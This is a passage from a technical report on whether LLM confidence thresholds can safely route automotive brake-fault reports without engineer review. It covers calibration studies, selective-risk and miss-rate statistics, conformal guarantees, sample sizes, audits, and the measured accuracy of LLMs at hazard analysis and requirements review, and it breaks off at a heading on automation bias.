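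A small model's confidence scores may be no use for ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) tested two established methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using variants of a general knowledge test. Having the model judge its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.46, and training a predictor of whether the model knows the answer gave 0.50, which is no better than chance. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), a paper on classifying automotive security vulnerabilities, reports that confidence scores have limited ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones, even when researchers vary the prompt or compare several responses. It therefore combines several signals to decide which cases a person should see.

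### Measurements on code and engineering tasks

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had three models write code for 100 security-critical programming tasks, with 20 attempts per task at each of six temperature settings. They counted code as secure only if it passed its functional tests and resisted a test attack, and compared these results with several kinds of score. They also asked the models to repair vulnerabilities in real software projects, where the relevant code is spread over many files.

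| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that was secure | 12–15% | 16–17% | 5–7% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| ECE of token probabilities | about 0.80 | about 0.80 | not available |
| Insecure code with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more, as a share of all code | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| ECE of stated confidence, project repairs | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

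The token probabilities performed worst because they measure how predictable the text is, and insecure code can look ordinary. The increase on project repairs is large, but its exact size is uncertain because another comparison in the paper has lower starting values, from 0.16 to 0.41.

Part of the error in stated security confidence arises because Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but then counted code that failed those tests as insecure. The models' estimates of whether the code would pass those tests don't have this problem, yet their error was even larger, with an ECE between 0.42 and 0.78. Two of the three models are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

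Newer coding agents, which plan and carry out whole programming tasks, have also overestimated how often they succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro on 22 per cent. All three predicted higher success rates, whether they estimated before the work, after it or in an adversarial review of the result. In one illustration, the estimate rose from 72 per cent before the agent wrote any code to 78 per cent during the work.

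A model's stated confidence can be informative. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence. The questions included mental puzzles and the exact wording of novels, so a good result does not carry over directly to brake reports.

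The same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average stated confidence, 97.9 and 97.8 out of 100, but GPT was right 97.1 per cent of the time and Gemini 84.3 per cent. If the brake supplier replaced its model and kept the 0.95 threshold, the number of wrong labels in the quality queue could change a lot.

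### Changed inputs

Calibration on one set of cases may not hold for another. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the later cases come from the same distribution, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the distribution changed. For the brake supplier, a new type of brake, a new market or a different form for workshop reports could change the distribution enough to make calibration worse.

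Rewording a question can change the answer even if the content stays the same. In experiments with Llama 2, an older model, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version was more sensitive to rephrased questions than the base version. The supplier can test its own tool by having engineers rewrite known safety-related reports as different drivers would word them, then comparing the scores.

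Irrelevant material can also reduce accuracy. Sánchez gave models questions about a folder of invented financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with the whole folder. Accuracy fell from 85.2 to 67.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 82.9 to 78.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the paper's conclusions depend on how strict the grading is, so the exact differences are uncertain. The sorting tool's input would change in a similar way if engineers chose the threshold using short problem reports and later attached the full service history to each one.

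### Rare cases

An overall calibration figure is a poor guide to a rare class. In the brake example, the 40 wrong labels among the 8,000 that pass are 8 per cent of all safety-related reports. A score of 0.95 still looks too cautious across the labels that pass, because 7,960 of them (99.5 per cent) are correct. Harmless reports are so numerous that they dominate any average, so the supplier has to examine the scores of the safety-related reports separately.

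The closest measurement to the supplier's task comes from *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), which tested models on sorting bug reports for the programming tool Eclipse by severity. After additional training on such reports, Llama 3 missed 64 per cent of the critical ones and Qwen 2.5 missed 31 per cent. CodeBERT, a smaller and older model, missed 53 per cent. The paper concludes that "no model here should route reports without a person checking the result". It measured only the labels, not confidence scores, so it does not show whether a threshold would have caught the missed reports.

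Evidence from medicine suggests that a threshold might not catch the most dangerous mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models and found that confidence in high-risk and unsafe answers stayed above 80 per cent, even when the models had clean evidence. For almost every model, confidence in dangerous wrong answers was indistinguishable from confidence in correct ones. Answering clinical questions is a different task, but a supplier should check for the same pattern before relying on a threshold for brake reports.

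### Instruction tuning

Developers first train an LLM to continue text, then to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The second stage makes it useful as an assistant but often harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this effect even where accuracy improves. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high benchmark scores reward confident guessing.

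Calibration seems to depend on the type of additional training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the same Mistral model, scoring confidence by how far a model's answers agreed in meaning. The base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on people's preferences between answers. Reasoning step by step before answering could also damage calibration. On mathematics problems, instruction-tuned models that reasoned this way were underconfident on one dataset and overconfident on another.

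The format of the conversation also affects the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. If the sorting tool produces a label and then prompts the same model to rate it, the score may be high partly for that reason. Presenting the label as a colleague's suggestion might reduce the effect, but the supplier would have to test this on its own reports.

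A model can still be well calibrated after further training, as the better results in *ConfidenceBench* show, but a newer model is not necessarily better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in that test, had the worst Brier score of the 15 models tested, at 0.367.

### Errors outside the model

All these scores apply to the question and the text that the model received. If the question is wrong, a correct answer to it can be useless. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the solutions were correct for the conjectures as written, but they relied on missing conditions and did not solve the problems that the mathematicians had meant. The brake supplier would have a similar problem if its prompt defined "safety-related" as involving a loss of braking force. A report of a car braking without a command would then be "not safety-related" by definition, and a high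 score for that answer would be justified.

The model may also lack information that a safety engineer would have. For example, a workshop might write "same fault as last week, see attachment", but the tool passes only the message text to the model. Sánchez notes that an agent may fail to find the evidence, or may find it without the relevant passage reaching the model in usable form. Either failure can produce a wrong answer, so a wrong answer alone is not enough to identify which part of the system failed.

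A model can also give a wrong label a high score when its input is corrupted. Suppose a web form cuts off reports after 200 characters. A driver complains at length about the clock display and then mentions that the brake pedal sank to the floor. The model receives only the part about the clock, labels the report "not safety-related" and gives it a score of 0.99. Both the label and the score are reasonable for the text the model received.

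The software around the model can also attach the wrong score even when the calculation is correct. *ConfidenceBench* asks for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and divides the answer by 100. If a programmer forgot that division in the sorting tool, a stated confidence of 3 per cent would count as 3 and pass the 0.95 threshold. Programmers also have to decide what happens when the software cannot read the model's answer. For such answers, ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded a confidence of 25 per cent. If a sorting tool instead reused the previous report's label and score, a brake failure reported after a misspelt message could go to the quality queue.

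## What a threshold can and cannot guarantee

A firm can test how well a confidence threshold works without understanding how the tool produces its scores. It applies the threshold to cases whose correct answers it already knows and counts the errors among those that pass. With enough cases, the count supports a statistical guarantee that the error rate is below some limit, but this may not be the error rate that matters for safety.

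### Coverage, selective risk and miss rate

Three measures describe what threshold routing does to the brake supplier's reports:

coverage = reports that pass / all reports = 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%

selective risk = wrong labels among the reports that pass / reports that pass = 40 / 8,000 = 0.5%

miss rate = escapes / all safety-related reports = 40 / 500 = 8%

An escape is a safety-related report that passes without review as if it were harmless. Only "not safety-related" labels can pass, so every wrong label that passes is an escape, and both error rates count the same 40 reports. They differ because selective risk divides by the 8,000 reports that pass, most of which are harmless and easy, while the miss rate divides by the 500 that need a safety engineer. The link between them is

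miss rate = selective risk × coverage / prevalence

where prevalence is the share of all reports that are safety-related. For the supplier, this gives 0.005 × 0.80 / 0.05 = 0.08. The rarer the dangerous cases are, the less selective risk reveals about them. If only 100 of the 10,000 reports were safety-related and 40 of them escaped, selective risk would still be 0.5 per cent, but the miss rate would be 40 per cent.

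Perfect calibration would not change this. If the 8,000 reports that pass had perfectly calibrated scores averaging 0.995, the expected number of wrong labels would be 8,000 × 0.005 = 40, the same as the actual number.

### From Chow to selective classification

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than LLMs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are known. If errors and rejections each carry a penalty, the best rule is to accept an answer only when the expected penalty for an error is lower than the penalty for a rejection.

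Under this rule, a threshold of 0.95 is right only if an escape costs 20 times as much as having an engineer read a report, because a calibrated score of 0.95 means a 5 per cent chance of error. If reading a report costs €25, the supplier is pricing an overlooked brake fault at €500. If the fault would instead cost €1 million, the threshold would have to be 0.999975, and checking calibration at that level would require more than 100,000 labelled reports.

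Firms seldom have a credible price for an escape, but they can set a threshold without one in two ways. A firm can limit the selective risk and pass as many cases as that limit allows, or it can fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a 2021 paper, covers both methods alongside the cost-based rule.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) takes the first of these routes and adds a guarantee. Its procedure sorts labelled cases by score and searches for a threshold. For each candidate, it calculates the highest error rate compatible with the observed mistakes, allowing for the several candidates tried. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the procedure guaranteed an error rate below 1 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence, while the classifier still answered about 78 per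 cent of the cases.

The proven limit holds even if the score is bad, because the guarantee comes from the labelled cases and the score only determines the order in which the procedure processes them. A bad score makes the procedure reject more cases or leaves the limit far above the target.

### How the test works

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalised this approach to many kinds of error. The user chooses a limit α for the error rate and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. The procedure initially assumes that a threshold's true error rate is above α, and accepts the threshold only if the labelled data make that assumption implausible. The p-value measures this plausibility. Here it is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly α.

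Trying many thresholds and keeping whichever one happens to pass would undermine the guarantee. One remedy is to test them in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first failure. No further correction for testing several thresholds is then needed.

Suppose the brake supplier has 2,000 old, reliably labelled reports that it did not use to develop the tool. It wants 95 per cent confidence that the selective risk is at most 1 per cent. The counts below are invented, and the row for 0.95 matches the running example.

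| Threshold | Reports that pass | Wrong labels among them | Selective risk | p-value | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 3 | 0.21% | 0.0005 | 3% |
| 0.97 | 1,550 | 6 | 0.39% | 0.005 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 1,600 | 8 | 0.50% | 0.022 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 1,680 | 14 | 0.83% | 0.30 | 14% |

The supplier can accept the first three thresholds because their p-values are below 0.05. It has to stop at 0.90 because, although the observed rate of 0.83 per cent is under the limit, a tool with a true rate of 1 per cent would do that well or better about 30 per cent of the time.

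The supplier's guarantee for its threshold of 0.95 is valid but of little use, because it limits the selective risk rather than the miss rate. A selective risk of 1 per cent would allow 80 escapes among 8,000 reports, or 16 per cent of the safety-related ones. The supplier could apply the same method to the miss rate, but its 2,000 reports include only 100 safety-related ones. With eight of those missed, it could claim at 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 14 per cent.

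Raising the threshold to 0.99 would reduce the number of safety-related reports that escape from 40 to about 15 a year, but engineers would have to read 3,000 reports instead of 2,000.

No procedure of this kind can make a score rank cases better than it does. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a minimum for the share of cases that any method must hold back when the overall error rate μ is above the limit α:

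share held back ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

If the supplier passed every report as harmless, 5 per cent of the labels would be wrong. To reduce that to 0.5 per cent, the supplier must hold back at least (0.05 − 0.005) / 0.995, or about 4.5 per cent, of the reports. A score that ranked the reports perfectly could therefore achieve the supplier's present selective risk with about 450 reports held back for review. The supplier's score ranks them poorly, so the supplier has to hold back 2,000.

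Kotte also tested how often a guarantee was available, using six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. At strict error limits, only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit qualified for one, depending on the statistical bound. The models' average confidence ranged from 74 to 97 per cent, while their error rates ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. The main obstacle was an overall error rate far above the limit, so stronger models would qualify more often.

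### How many labelled reports a guarantee needs

The smallest possible sample is one in which no errors turn up. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the calculation for a threshold that the firm fixed in advance. If the true error rate is α, the chance of seeing no errors in k independent cases is (1 − α)<sup>k</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

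k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

which is roughly 3 / α.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed, with no errors | Labelled reports in total |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk of at most 0.1% | 2,995 reports that pass | about 3,744 at 80% coverage |
| Miss rate of at most 1% | 299 safety-related reports | about 5,980 at 5% prevalence |

The first claim, a selective risk of 0.1 per cent, sounds much stricter than the second, but it still allows eight escapes among 8,000 reports, which corresponds to a miss rate of 1.6 per cent.

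Taking 299 safety-related reports from the supplier's archive would be less work than labelling 5,980 new ones, but it would probably make the tool look better than it is. The archive contains only reports that somebody recognised as safety-related, so it probably has too few of the oddly worded ones that both people and the tool overlook.

These totals also assume that the tool misses no safety-related reports. The supplier's present tool would miss about 24 of the 299, so the test would only show that it fails. Even a good tool may miss one by chance. A plan that allows one miss needs 473 safety-related reports, or about 9,460 labelled reports in total, nearly a year's supply. The supplier has to choose the plan before it looks at the results, because adding reports until the tool passes would invalidate the confidence level.

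### What the guarantee assumes

Every such guarantee depends on the labelled cases being a fair sample of later cases. Tan says that to establish this, a firm needs a declared population of recurring cases, one fixed version of the AI system, trusted reference labels, and monitoring for changes in the population. A vehicle programme makes all four harder to achieve.

A threshold that a supplier calibrates early in a programme may not hold after the start of production, because different people then write most of the reports. Early reports come mostly from test drivers and software testers, who use technical terms, while later ones come mostly from workshops and customers. When Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a hard test, since the new datasets had overall error rates above the target, but a supplier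 would not know in advance whether its new reports were just as hard.

Continuously adjusting the threshold as errors come to light reduced violations from 60 to 4 per cent when change was gradual, but it did not solve the problem in those 14 cases. The adjustment also depends on someone checking whether the labels that passed were right, and under threshold routing nobody reads the reports with those labels.

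The calculations treat each report as an independent trial, but many reports can describe the same fault. If a software release introduces one fault and 60 drivers report it, a tool that misreads the first report may well misread most of the others. A test set of 299 safety-related reports about 30 faults is therefore closer to 30 independent cases than to 299, and would support a much weaker claim. The supplier should group its test reports by fault before counting them.

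The guarantee applies to one combination of model, prompt and threshold, and Tan requires a new calibration after any material change. A supplier that needs 5,980 labelled reports each time will be reluctant to improve its prompt. If it reuses the same reports after each revision, it will gradually fit the tool to them. Yu and Liu avoid this by using separate parts of the data to build the tool, choose the candidate thresholds and certify the result, and they use the certification data only once.

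A study cannot establish a miss rate of 1 per cent if the engineers who label the reports miss more than that themselves. The problem is worst when they make the same mistakes as the tool. If both attribute a soft brake pedal after a cold start to normal wear, the study counts the tool's answer as correct. Having two engineers label each report separately, without seeing the tool's answer, would reduce this problem but double the cost of labelling.

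Even if all the assumptions hold, the 95 per cent applies to the calibration. About one calibration in 20 could approve a threshold that does not meet the limit, and the firm would have no sign that its own calibration had done so. The guarantee also does not establish that any particular label is right.

### What an audit finds

A supplier that does not trust its calibration can check the reports after they pass. Suppose a safety engineer reads a random 5 per cent of the 8,000 reports, or 400 a year. On average, the sample contains two of the 40 escapes. The chance that it contains none is about 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or 13 per cent.

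A clean audit is therefore weak evidence. If an audit of 400 reports finds no escapes, the selective risk could still be as high as 0.75 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean about 60 escapes. Finding two escapes would give the correct estimate of 40, but the true number could still be as high as 125.

The audit is better at detecting a large increase in escapes. If a change to the model tripled the number of escapes to 120, the engineer would find six on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2 per cent.

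On average, the share of escapes that a random audit catches equals the share of reports that the engineer reads. A firm that audits 5 per cent of its reports can measure its error rate, but it corrects only about one error in 20, so an audit that finds two escapes leaves about 38 in the quality queue. To catch 95 per cent of escapes, the engineer would have to read 7,600 reports.

Sampling only the reports that passed also misses the mistakes people make with the rest. Lawyers have had this problem when using software to find relevant documents in large collections for a court case, because they often check the result by sampling only the documents that the software discarded. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which such a sample suggested that the process had found 100 per cent of the relevant documents. A blinded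 expert review of a random sample from the whole collection put the figure at 64 per cent. The software had discarded nothing relevant, but human reviewers had rejected many relevant documents that it showed them.

The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but two US courts have also rejected the narrower sample and required a sample from every group of documents. He also suggests that reviewers who know every document in front of them was already judged irrelevant may be biased toward agreeing with that judgment.

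Routing between two AI models leaves the same gap. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answered general-knowledge questions and passed those on which its score was too low to a larger model. The guarantee set a 20 per cent limit on errors, but it covered only the answers the small model kept. The small model was wrong on 8 per cent of those, while the error rate of the whole system was 16 per cent because the larger model got about a third of the harder questions wrong.

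The same would happen at the brake supplier if a safety engineer read the 2,000 doubtful reports and wrongly dismissed 20 of the 460 safety-related ones. The whole process would then miss 60 of the 500 safety-related reports, or 12 per cent, but the audit of the 8,000 would still give an estimate of about 40 missed reports. To measure the whole process, the supplier has to draw its sample from all 10,000 reports and have it reviewed by someone who cannot see how each report was routed.

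### Why a score is not a qualification measure

A high score is not a substitute for classifying or qualifying the tool, because the score comes from the same tool whose mistakes are in question. A labelled sample gives outside evidence of how accurate the tool is on average, but no evidence independent of the tool shows whether a particular report that passes is one of the 40 escapes or one of the 7,960 correct labels.

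A confidence score also describes only one output, whereas qualification covers every way the tool could fail in a stated use. For example, a tool that assigns a score of 0.99 to one report may still have lost another report.

The score does not reflect severity either. A report about a worn brake pad warning and one about a pedal that sinks to the floor can both score 0.96. A firm can partly correct for this during calibration, because *Learn then Test* works with any error measure the user chooses, including one that gives dangerous mistakes more weight. But the most severe cases are the rarest. If 50 of the supplier's 500 safety-related reports each year concerned ASIL D hazards, the supplier would need six years to collect the 299 required to show that the tool misses at most 1 per cent of them.

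The most serious objection concerns tool error detection (TD), the judgement of how likely the process is to catch the tool's mistakes. If the supplier skips the engineer's check because a score is high, it cannot also count that score as the check. Each time the supplier lowers the threshold, more reports pass unread, so it has less reason to trust detection even though the tool has not changed.

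### When a calibrated threshold is good evidence

Someone who favours threshold routing can accept all of this and answer that the proposal is to qualify a fixed rule, not a bare score. The firm has tested the rule on labelled cases, and its error rate has a proven limit. This evidence comes from outside the tool and concerns the whole population of cases, and most firms have less evidence about the people who do the job now.

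This is a good reply, and Tan accepts it. Under his framework, a firm can use a calibrated threshold to decide which AI outputs to use in safety-critical engineering, provided that the threshold limits the selective risk and guarantees a minimum coverage. Without the coverage requirement, a threshold could meet the risk limit by rejecting every output. Tan rules out calibrated thresholds for one-off decisions, which have no population to sample from. His case study, the analysis of part of an aircraft wing, did not use a calibrated threshold, and his example of a suitable task is hypothetical.

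Tests on recurring tasks with clear answers are encouraging. *LEC* (2025) presents a method for setting such thresholds. With a target error rate of 5 per cent among accepted answers to general-knowledge questions, the method achieved an average of 4.97 per cent with one model over 500 random splits of the data. An average so close to the target suggests that some splits exceeded it, so a safety application would need a limit that holds with high probability. *HyPAC* (2026) applies the idea to data labelling, dividing the work between LLMs and people to save money while keeping the overall labelling error within a proven bound.

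A firm's current process may also be worse than the firm thinks. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that, in the Redgrave study, a generative AI tool found 88 per cent of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004, while the process with a 24-person review team found 64 per cent. A firm that rejects an AI tool because it makes errors should measure the errors in its current process.

Tan gives a condition for when a threshold improves on the existing process. In simplified form, with the same people handling the cases that do not pass equally well as before:

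change in the share of correct results = coverage × (people's error rate on the cases that pass − selective risk)

This assumes that the test labels capture the real requirement. If they don't, the firm must also subtract the share of accepted outputs that meet the written definition but not the real requirement.

People's error rate has to be measured on the cases that the tool would pass, which are usually the easy ones. Suppose the brake supplier's engineers would miss 50 safety-related reports if they read all 10,000, a miss rate of 10 per cent. The tool's 8 per cent looks better. But if 30 of those 50 are among the 8,000 reports that the tool would pass, using the tool makes the result worse. The tool lets 40 safety-related reports through and the engineers still miss 20 among the rest, for a total of 60 instead of 50. The formula gives 0.8 × (0.00375 − 0.005) = −0.001, or ten more wrong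 results per 10,000 reports. The aviation yardstick, under which a tool must be as good as the process it replaces, can therefore mislead a firm that compares only the two overall miss rates.

A calibrated threshold is most convincing where errors are common enough to measure, roughly equal in harm and likely to be caught later. Suppose the supplier uses an LLM to match 50,000 test results a year to the requirements they verify. Engineers can label a few thousand matches quickly and will rarely disagree. Selective risk is the right measure here because there is no rare class whose errors an average would mask. A later check that compares every requirement with its matched tests before release should catch many of the remaining wrong matches. The supplier could use the proven limit as part of its validation evidence and the later check to support its TD rating.

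Sorting brake reports has almost none of these advantages. The supplier would need a much better tool and about 5,980 newly labelled reports, and would have to repeat the exercise after every material change to the model or the prompt. If all this succeeded, the supplier could claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. That would still allow five escapes a year, which the supplier would need some other way to find.

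## How accurate AI safety analysis is, and what human reviewers miss

A firm that cannot rely on a tool's confidence score can have an engineer check the output instead. If the check is effective, the firm can claim high confidence in error detection (TD1) and does not have to qualify the tool. Whether the claim holds depends on what mistakes AI tools make in safety work and how many of them the engineer notices. Researchers have tested the tools on several tasks, but most evidence about reviewers comes from outside safety engineering.

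### Hazard analysis and ASIL ratings

The most direct test on ISO 26262 work comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 hazard analyses from industrial projects, all about a vehicle producing unintended drive force. Each case describes a driving situation, including the road, weather, speeds and other road users. Certified safety engineers had written the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements.

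Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, worked on 1,000 of these cases, with three worked examples in each prompt. They had to describe the hazardous event and rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. Wu and colleagues scored the ratings with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. The F1 score for a class such as ASIL C is high only if the model finds most of the ASIL C cases and most of its ASIL C answers are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

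| Rating | Best model | Fixed rules | Model set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The fixed rules are a small program that Wu and colleagues wrote for comparison. For example, it gives the highest severity to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and bases severity on the difference in speed in other cases. Each model received two kinds of prompt, making 18 set-ups in total. No set-up gave the right ASIL in more than 53.3 per cent of cases.

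The most dangerous mistake is to rate a real hazard as QM, because the engineers would then derive no safety goal from it. Overall, the nine models made this mistake in 14.9 per cent of the cases that the engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. When the prompt told the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 per cent. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Despite this, the written reasoning may make an answer look more careful to a reviewer.

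Other mistakes were overly cautious. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers judged this simple to control (C1), which gives ASIL B at the highest severity and exposure. The model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. Such a mistake adds development work but doesn't leave a hazard unaddressed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions but rate risk poorly. Their scores only partly support this. With worked examples alone, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for reproducing the engineers' chain of cause and effect. One description omitted the downhill slope and the 33-metre distance to the next vehicle, both of which affect how well a driver could react. The low scores may be partly unfair, since a description can differ from the engineers'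 text and still be valid.

The test covers one malfunction and models without access to a firm's own data, so the results for brakes could be better or worse. It is still much stronger evidence than most earlier work, which is summarised in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026). In 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64 per cent of an LLM's hazard analysis responses contained useful information. A response can be useful and still omit the worst hazard, so this figure is little help in judging whether a firm could rely on the analysis. In a 2024 study of STPA, a method for finding control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, experts had to correct about half of ChatGPT-4's entries. In a 2025 test on process-industry hazards, between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios from four leading models were valid.

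Small tests can also make a tool look better than it is. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) relies on examples from the STPA handbook and acknowledges that the models may have seen them in training. The tool may therefore perform worse on a new brake controller, which has no published analysis that could have been in the training data.

### Failure modes and fault trees

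Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) depends heavily on knowing how the particular system's components can fail. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) tested this indirectly by having an LLM write reports on engine faults. The reports covered an average of 34.3 per cent of the relevant causal chains without an FMEA to draw on, and 70.6 per cent with FMEA knowledge supplied. That knowledge came from an existing analysis, which an engineer writing the first FMEA for a new brake would not have.

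There is less evidence on fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as loss of braking, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Siddique cites recent demonstrations that LLMs can generate fault trees, but gives no error rates.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of recent papers on LLMs in safety engineering, reports that models across these methods repeatedly miss rare hazards, produce generic or duplicate entries and propose weak countermeasures. A reviewer can delete a duplicate in seconds, but has to redo part of the analysis to find a rare hazard the model missed.

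### Reviewing requirements and safety arguments

AI tools can also check what people have written. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. The models had to decide whether each requirement was ambiguous, incomplete, unnecessary, incorrect or otherwise faulty, and each model reviewed the whole set 100 times. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, judged the requirements separately and then agreed on the reference answers.

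Claude Opus 4.7 found a median of 33 per cent of the issues, and individual runs ranged from 13 to 50 per cent. About half of the issues it raised were false alarms. Its accuracy was 74 per cent, the same as a program that never raised an issue would have scored, because only 26 per cent of the entries in the reference contained one.

GPT-5 had the highest detection rate, a median of 47 per cent, but it also raised a false alarm on 24 per cent of the entries without an issue. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the 47 per cent to an Anthropic model. GPT-5.5, released eight months later, found only 30 per cent of the issues.

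How well Claude Opus 4.7 detected issues depended heavily on their type. It usually found about half of the ambiguous wording. But in 100 runs it never identified a requirement that the experts considered unnecessary, and it often labelled requirements unnecessary that the experts had accepted. It missed a median of 89 per cent of the incorrect requirements. To find these, a reviewer has to know what the system is for, because the wording doesn't reveal the error. For example, a brake requirement can be clearly worded but give the wrong pressure value.

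Thirteen requirements are a small sample. The prompt contained no examples, so a firm could probably get better results with some effort. Shefa and colleagues also tested the models on 20 requirements that students with no training in systems engineering had written in 20 minutes. All ten models found a larger share of the issues in these, and GPT-5 found 61 per cent. The tools seem to help most with poor drafts, but ASIL D requirements should be well past that stage by the time anyone reviews them.

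Reviewing the argument in a safety case requires even more judgement. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write 960 reviews of four such arguments, including one about the security of messaging software. DeepSeek-R1 identified an unsupported claim of overdose protection in the case for an infusion pump. The models also referred to parts of the argument that did not exist and did not list all the duplicate labels.

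Yu and colleagues had no reference answers, so one assessor rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were. The reviews often looked helpful to the assessor, but the ratings do not measure how many flaws the models overlooked. The models are also well behind current ones, so the result is even weaker evidence that current models would do well or badly.

### Why this work resists scoring

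A safety analysis can't be tested by running it, as code can. A hazard's correct rating also depends on the setting. In one of Siddique's examples, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of a person with dementia. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by specifying the driving situation in detail, but their results apply only to situations of that kind.

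Nobody can confirm in advance that a hazard analysis is complete. A missed hazard may be discovered only through an accident, years after the design decisions. Researchers therefore compare a model's list of hazards with one from experts. If the model's list includes a real hazard that the experts overlooked, that hazard does not raise the model's score and may lower it.

The experts also disagree with each other. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two reviewers had rated 172 objections that GPT-4 raised to safety arguments. The arguments concerned an adaptive cruise control and a particle accelerator. For each objection, the reviewers rated how well it described the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered, on a scale from 0 to 2. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance:

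κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching ratings, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each rating. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. When rating the reasons in the cruise control objections, the two reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, or 56 per cent. Since both gave mostly high ratings, they would have agreed in about 57 per cent of cases by chance, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six results was 0.44. On a similar measure for more than two raters, the four models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between −0.16 and 0.15.

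Disagreement this large limits what a firm can learn from comparing a tool with one engineer. If the two differ on a controllability rating, the engineer may be wrong. The two reviewers in the test by Wu and colleagues did agree on about 90 per cent of the ratings. But they had trained on the rating rules beforehand and were reviewing existing ratings, which probably made agreement easier than rating from scratch.

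### Automation bias

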